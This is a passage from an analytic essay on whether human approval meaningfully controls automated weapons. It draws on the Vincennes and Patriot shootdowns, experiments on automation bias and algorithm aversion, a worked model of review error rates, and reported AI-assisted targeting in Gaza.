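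The false identification began with the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio signal and reads the code its transponder returns. The sailor checking codes had set the equipment to read replies from around Bandar Abbas and left it that way for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Signals were carrying unusually far that day, so the reply that led the crew to identify Flight 655 as an F-14 may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The same sailor had checked the airline timetable, but the flight was late.

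A second mistake came in the last half-minute before the decision. A petty officer reported, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on as fact without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser told the inquiry. Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger, and the large shared screens could not show altitude.

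Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for roughly the last three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

About three minutes before the launch, Rogers's crew also asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, to agree to it. Less agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and had to rely on the crew's description of an approaching F-14, so his approval added no new information. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft the crew was addressing, and Fogarty thought the pilots, busy with their climb, were probably not listening to the distress frequency.

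This attack easily meets the condition on positive action. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because it was giving off no radar signals, and later turned a key to launch the missiles. The attack fails the condition on information. The correct information was on board the whole time, and the ship's computer had brought it together, but nobody who could stop the attack had done so. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone. This is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

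Fogarty's superiors disagreed about whether accurate information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since an attacker could also use a civilian code or fly along an airway. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats until somebody proved otherwise, and added, "The proof never came." This reasoning reverses Additional Protocol I's presumption of civilian status, and it would mean that hardly any information could have saved an airliner that didn't answer the radio. Crowe may still be right about what most captains would have done.

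*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces part of the error to the design of Aegis in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Vincennes did not have one, so during the fight operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different moments. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier, which might explain why some of the crew thought the target was descending. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link and suggested that someone may have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. The inquiry found that Aegis worked as designed, but a system that records altitude correctly can still display it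 in a way that is easy to misread.

### Consent and veto

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, which the US Army first fielded in 1984. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist, looks back on more than 35 years of work with the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator consents (the operator is "in the loop"), while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it (the operator is "on the loop").

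The difference between consent and a veto matters most when the operator is distracted, confused or slow. If the operator doesn't act in time, a system that needs consent holds its fire, which could be disastrous if the approaching object is a missile. A system that fires unless vetoed shoots the object down, even if it is an airliner.

An operator with a minute to consent has to find sufficient reason to fire, whereas one with a minute to use a veto has to notice that a track looks wrong, work out why, trust that judgement over the computer's and intervene before the launch. An Army general described the second job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They must stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, and they lose practice at the work they may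 suddenly have to take over.

Requiring the crew's consent before firing is safer than automatic mode only if the crew can realistically refuse. A crew that has learned to approve whatever the computer recommends will approve firing at nearly every target that automatic mode would have fired at. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Patriot's engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles, designed to intercept them at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft and airliners also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but reversed this instruction after Patriot fought Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against relying on the mode in a paper the following year, but his warning had no effect.

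### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer identified anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, but the board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them.

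The Patriot crew checked the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery couldn't try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

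The ministry describes the crew as deciding to launch, which sounds like consent, while Hawley attributes both 2003 shootings to reliance on the automatic mode. On either account, the crew knew almost nothing about the target except how the computer had labelled it and that its transponder had not replied. They knew only slightly more than a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

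Commanders responded by improvising a consent step. According to Hawley, they left the computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, a supposed ballistic missile appeared on Patriot screens. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor struck the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

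The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. If that is right, somebody approved the launch on false information, much as Rogers had. Hawley assessed the shootings for the Army and talked to its investigators, so he may have known more about the order, but he was writing more than a decade later.

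Hawley's version shows that the condition on positive action is incomplete. The director gave the order deliberately, and no missile would have launched without it. Yet the director did not intend to attack anything, and either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. A positive action should count only if the person knows that it starts an attack. A command is risky to rely on if its effect depends on a mode that someone has set elsewhere.

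The agreement between the batteries was also misleading. Central Command found that each battery's report made the other crews more confident. *Machine Failing* attributes the false track to radars operating close together and following the same aircraft, which could create "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles. The second radar may therefore have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. Crews had some reason for suspicion, since a press report in the AI Incident Database describes operators in the same war wondering whether targets were real or just produced by the computer.

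The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. During 30 days of war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who approved every alert would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The same error rate would hardly matter if there were many missiles and few friendly aircraft. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

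### Who answered, and what changed

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action over the Vincennes, but Crist still issued the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe advised against the letter, partly because such letters are supposed to stay private and this one could not. The Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

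The first public explanation was also inaccurate. Crowe initially said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Almost seven weeks later, Fogarty's report showed that it had been climbing inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The ship's radio warnings had also placed the Vincennes in international waters, but *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history, puts it in Iranian waters.

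The inquiry led to plans to correct the problems. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, IFF equipment that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some drones fly like airliners. The Pentagon also planned psychological tests for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy partly provided accountability in the sense of explaining the deaths and correcting the causes, but nobody faced personal consequences.

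The Patriot crews fared similarly. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and that nobody faced charges or discipline. After the F/A-18 shooting, Hawley recalls, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Central Command told The Washington Post that no discipline was warranted, and White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want any.

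Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. That is a good defence of the crews, but it shifts the question of responsibility to the people who chose the broad criteria, the operating mode and the short training. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the main IFF system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. *Machine Failing* extends responsibility to procurement officials and to Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, because crews could comment on the design only when it was too late to change much. The official findings held none of these people to account.

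After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. British commanders called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003.

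In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. People again decided to fire, and the sailors on duty did not know that their IFF system had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy judged the captain more harshly than it had judged the captain of the Vincennes in 1988, calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent". It said that it had held people accountable, but kept the penalties secret. It also spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

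### An exception for incoming missiles

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many ballistic missiles attack at once. Having to approve each shot could overwhelm operators, and the delay would endanger people on the ground. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Even Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks clearly requires a high level of automation, and he warns that operators can also trust a system too little.

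Missiles are also unusual targets because they have no crew, cannot surrender and serve no civilian purpose, so the questions that a person should ask before an attack have much the same answers every time. Hawley writes that the Air Force's requirement for approval effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there is often no time to ask a higher authority about a ballistic missile. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

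An American law that Hawley cites nevertheless barred federal agencies from supporting certain defences against strategic missiles if they could open fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley is sceptical of how such requirements work in practice, because officials have never clearly defined "positive human control" and tend to consider it satisfied by little more than a person's presence at the controls.

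If switching on a missile battery's automatic mode counts as the positive action, it is hard to explain why launching a drone that hunts vehicles all afternoon should not. An exception for "defence" would be too wide, because Rogers also believed he was defending his ship. An exception for weapons that fire only at missiles would be narrower, but it would still have covered both Patriot shootings, because the computer had classified each aircraft as a missile.

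The exception therefore has to depend on facts that people can check before they switch modes. Limiting it to mass attacks would have excluded both 2003 cases, in which crews faced a single supposed missile. That limit may be too strict, because Hawley thinks engaging even one ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for direct human control. A more workable rule would allow automatic fire at missiles for a limited time in airspace that commanders have kept clear of aircraft. It would require tested IFF equipment, a working link to the wider air picture, and criteria that match the enemy's actual missiles. A named officer would confirm these conditions, and a trained crew would be able to stop the system.

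The battery that shot down the Tornado would have failed that rule on its codes, link and criteria, and nobody had cleared the airspace in which the F/A-18 was flying. The rule would drop the requirement for a separate human act for each missile but keep the condition on information, and the officer who switched on the automatic mode would answer for the result. If the link failed or a friendly aircraft entered the zone, the crew would have to go back to approving each engagement, and a real missile might get through while they decided.

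## Experiments on people who check a machine's recommendation

Requiring an officer to approve each target protects people only if the officer notices when the machine is wrong. A reviewer with automation bias lets the machine's mistakes through. A reviewer may also show algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output despite good reason to trust it, much as the crew of the Vincennes acted against what Aegis had correctly recorded. Researchers have measured both tendencies in laboratory, classroom and online studies in which no lives were at stake.

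### From missile displays to aircraft silhouettes

In the early 2000s Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked on the control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Tests of a rough prototype showed that automation bias could affect operators when they chose new targets, and giving the computer more of the task did not necessarily improve their performance. Cummings later warned, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), that decision-support software is particularly prone to ethical problems over automation and accountability.

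In another Tomahawk experiment, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues examined whether strike planners rely more on software when they are short of time. Planners under time pressure used it significantly more often but did not significantly change how they approached the problem. These experiments suggested that automation bias could affect missile operators, but did not show how often a reviewer would miss a wrong target.

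*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including Sweden, Japan, China, Russia and the United States. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

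In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Participants were told that the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They did not know that the advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this prediction. In the rounds with AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People also followed advice more readily when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers after AI advice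 more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure how often people made a mistake by following the machine. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss. Someone that unsure might sensibly defer to a well-tested adviser. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what makes people rely on advice, but weaker evidence that they rely on it too much.

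Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ. Their later work with Army cadets casts doubt on that argument.

### A robot that guesses

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from bad advice more directly. They ran one experiment with 135 people from a university sample and another online with 423 people from more varied backgrounds. Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone.

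In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

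When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the first experiment, 72.1% of initial identifications were right, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing. Participants reversed their decisions on whether to kill about as often as their identifications.

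Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Participants reversed their identifications 65.1% of the time even when the verdict that contradicted them came from a plain machine and appeared in a text box. Their initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 49 out of 100 among people who reversed and 66 among those who did not. Participants were also more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

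Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not try to model real military procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. Participants could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. The experiment therefore resembles a review in which an officer sees a name and a recommendation but cannot open the file behind them. Such a review already fails Article 36's condition on information, and these results suggest that the officer's approval would catch few mistakes.

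### Do soldiers check better?

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

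When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also responded more to how the adviser's testing was described than to whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. All the cadets came from one selective academy, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit. They were also future officers who had not yet spent months approving targets.

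Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people were more inclined to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and someone who keeps a right answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected advice. For the public, they count 1,592 cases, very close to the total number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, AI advice in about 45% of them). The result on wrong advice is more reliable because it counts only people who switched their answer.

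The largest experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

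This is valuable evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. But comparing trust in the two sources does not show whether participants noticed mistakes. If officers approved 90% of proposals from colleagues and 80% of those from software, they would be averse to the algorithm but could still be approving nearly every wrong target from both. Answering a survey also differs from working through a long list of targets during a war, when commanders want results and nobody is studying how carefully each person decides. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

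*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which officer cadets watched video clips while playing the gunner of a remotely operated weapon. A stranger approached the gunner's colleagues and produced a rifle, a handgun, a camera or a phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct computer label, an incorrect one or none. After 54 cadets had seen clear footage, the researchers darkened and blurred it for another 27, expecting the labels to matter more.

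The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. The cadets chose correctly 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage. Their worst mistakes involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. For one version of the clear scene, the researchers estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision when the stranger held a rifle, but only 32% when it was the camera, meaning cadets would probably have shot about two-thirds of the people holding it.

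The cadets mostly relied on what they saw, which protected them from wrong labels but kept right labels from doing much to correct them. The sample was small, especially in the blurred round, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of the labels. The result applies best to a gunner who can see the person. An analyst who receives a finished recommendation from a database is more like Holbrook's participants.

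Software may also influence judgements that have no agreed right answer, such as how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then faced an imaginary choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answers. Robots and humans were about equally persuasive. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

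Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The dilemma also involved millions of deaths, which made it very different from an ordinary strike. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer's judgement of proportionality may depend partly on which consideration the software presents.

### Less time to look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the psychologists Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a skill that armies and police both use. They asked 129 American adults whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's result, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

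The system's recommendations raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone would have scored 92.3%. Participants overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to its answer 33% of the time, while those who had felt certain switched 6.7% of the time.

Participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for two seconds rather than ten, but they did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, as Hua and colleagues had expected they would. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out an effect. With ten seconds of viewing, participants' accuracy on those errors fell by about 31% relative to their first answers, and with two seconds it fell by about 44%. An earlier version of the experiment,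 with faces that proved too easy, found no significant effects.

Passport officers and target analysts have more practice than these participants, though Hua and colleagues note that experience does not reliably improve face matching. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, an Italian study of facial recognition, points out that trained operators in real cases usually have time to deliberate and check repeatedly. Criminal investigators may have that time, but the Patriot crews did not. Reviewers of targets in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds per approval, twice the longest viewing time in the face-matching experiment, but they were supposedly judging whether a person was a lawful target, which takes more than comparing two photographs.

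### How many wrong targets remain after a review

The effect of a review depends on how often reviewers reject wrong targets and how often they reject right ones. Let *e* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of right ones that they reject by mistake. The share of approved targets that are still wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

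The numerator is the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve, and the denominator is the total number they approve. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers who reject half of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones will approve 50 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so about 5.5% of the approved targets are wrong. The table varies only one of these assumptions, the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject.

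| Share of wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 955 | 10.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 75 | 930 | 8.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 75% | 25 | 880 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

Reviewers who catch only 5% of the wrong targets reject right and wrong ones at the same rate, so they shorten the list without making it more accurate. An army therefore cannot prove that its reviews work by counting the targets its officers rejected. It would have to know how many of those targets were wrong.

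None of the experiments measured the share of machine errors that reviewers catch in real target reviews. The study by Kahn and colleagues allows a rough guess for their aircraft task. If participants' first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, the cadets would have reached the right answer in roughly two-thirds of the easy rounds with wrong AI advice, and the public in about one-third. With the other figures unchanged, those catch rates would leave about 4% and 7% of approved targets wrong. Real reviewers could easily do worse, because participants in those rounds could see the features they needed, while an intelligence file may lack the fact that would expose the mistake.

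Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose only 2% of proposals are wrong, but reviewers, used to good advice, catch only a tenth of the mistakes. About 1.9% of approved targets would then be wrong. That is much better than 5.5%, but nearly all the improvement comes from the software, and the human check lowers the error rate only from 2% to about 1.9%.

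The number of wrong targets approved also depends on volume, which percentages don't show. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If a tenth of each list were wrong, the human process would produce ten wrong targets a year even without any review. The AI system would produce about 1,825, and reviewers who caught half would still approve more than 900. Shereshevsky worries instead that even if every target were lawful, armies would destroy far more targets because they would no longer run out.

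A second reviewer helps if that person makes different mistakes from the first. In the example of 1,000 targets, an equally skilled reviewer working independently would reduce the wrong targets from 50 to 25, leaving about 3% of the approved list wrong. If both reviewers read the same summary and miss the same things, the second will catch few additional errors. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* describes research on flight crews that suggests how this happens. Crews who received wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with one another before deciding.

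### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, though the task was planning healthy meals. In the Holbrook team's own experiments, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Participants in the aircraft and face-matching studies also answered first. None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they cannot show how much answering first helped, but it is clearly not enough when people have no evidence to re-examine.

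Forming an independent view still helps because it leaves a record of disagreements that someone else can investigate. Hua and colleagues also cite research in which statistically combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. But an officer who receives a list of proposed targets already knows that the software has recommended everything on it. To get an independent judgement, an army would have to show the officer the evidence without the recommendation and mix in cases the software had rejected. If it also added test cases with known answers, it could measure the share of mistakes its reviewers catch.

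The case for showing the evidence behind a proposal is stronger, though still indirect. Participants who could rely only on memory mostly deferred to a robot that was guessing, while Australian cadets who could see the stranger largely ignored the labels. The tasks and the people also differed, so access to evidence may not explain the whole contrast. In the Israeli study, more detailed information made participants as willing to approve strikes on the software's intelligence as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the intelligence is right. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that designs that get people to verify an output independently work best, whereas explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A reviewer can check a drone photograph with a time and place, but a statement that someone's behaviour matches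 a militant pattern mostly repeats the recommendation.

In the aircraft experiments, people were more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate than that of an adviser still in testing. A confidence score can therefore mislead reviewers similarly unless someone has checked that it matches the system's real accuracy in that setting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. The West Point results fit that advice, but CSET also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

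None of these studies tested a limit on reviews per hour. The closest evidence comes from studies of time pressure, in which people with less time relied more on automation but did not clearly accept more of its errors. Limiting how long someone can look at a photograph also differs from making them review files all day, when fatigue and boredom may matter more. A limit is still a sensible precaution because reviewers need time to examine the evidence, but the right number would depend on how long a proper check takes for that kind of target.

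Commanders would have to set that limit, and they also decide how many targets they want. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, decisions made high in the organisation cause the resulting mistakes, even if no individual reviewer is biased. A daily quota that leaves no time to read the files would cause mistakes in much the same way.

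## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza

Israel went to war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Two days into the war, it was running short of approved targets. When the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) takes this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than 400 a day and over twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

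Software reportedly helped close the gap. The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI tools for finding targets. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people, and another called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when those people came home. A third tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggested buildings to attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of this account.

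### How a name became a bombed house

In earlier wars, Israeli officers could add a person to the list of people to be killed at home only after a long process they called incrimination. They cross-checked evidence that the person was a senior operative, found the home address and worked out when the person was there. This was feasible for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, Abraham reports, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, although it had not routinely tracked junior members.

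Lavender supplied candidates by giving almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the method was "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers give an algorithm examples of known militants and data on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm identifies features the known militants share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match those features.

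A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". Its clues that someone is a militant include being in a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. These are poor clues in a war that makes people flee their homes and lend each other phones. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If so, civilians could get higher scores because their phone habits resembled those of a civil defence worker.

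Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. According to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing with the threshold. Commanders shouted for more targets, and officers lowered the threshold on days when there were too few.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names. They judged Lavender right about Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. From then on, the officers said, they did not have to ask why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. The remaining check on a junior target was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks, and an officer could check this by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about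 20 seconds on each target at this stage, checked dozens a day, and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Officers then entered the approved names into tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered their family home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names because the number of attacks had fallen, without consulting anyone.

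The officers then checked whether the strike would stay within a fixed limit on civilian deaths. One source put the limit for a junior militant at 15 and another at 20, and B. said it dropped to five after the first week before rising again. For senior commanders, the army sometimes authorised more than 100. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive ones, so it tended to strike them in low buildings, which collapsed on everyone inside.

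Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number of pre-war residents and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. Abraham explains that if half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten counted as a house of five. But families tend to leave together, so such a house was more likely to be full or empty than half full, and it might also have been sheltering relatives from elsewhere. With a limit of five, the estimate would have allowed a bomb on a house with all ten people at home.

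Hours could pass between the alert that a target was home and the airstrike. In one case, a source said, the target was home at 8 p.m. but had moved by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m., and two other families with children were in the building. After strikes on junior targets, officers learned whether the building had blown up but did not check who had died.

Less is known about the Gospel. According to press reports summarised by Human Rights Watch, it suggested targets of three kinds, namely tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which were civilian structures that the army attacked to make the population put pressure on Hamas. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory".

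### What 20 seconds and 10% add up to

Approving 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One officer working 40 hours a week could finish in just over five weeks, and ten officers could do it in about three days.

The officers did not say how many of the 37,000 names the army approved or bombed, and the 20 seconds did not include the check on civilian harm, so these figures do not show that anyone spent 206 hours approving 37,000 people. The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One source said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with a sweeping approval that came about two weeks into the war. Another said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later.

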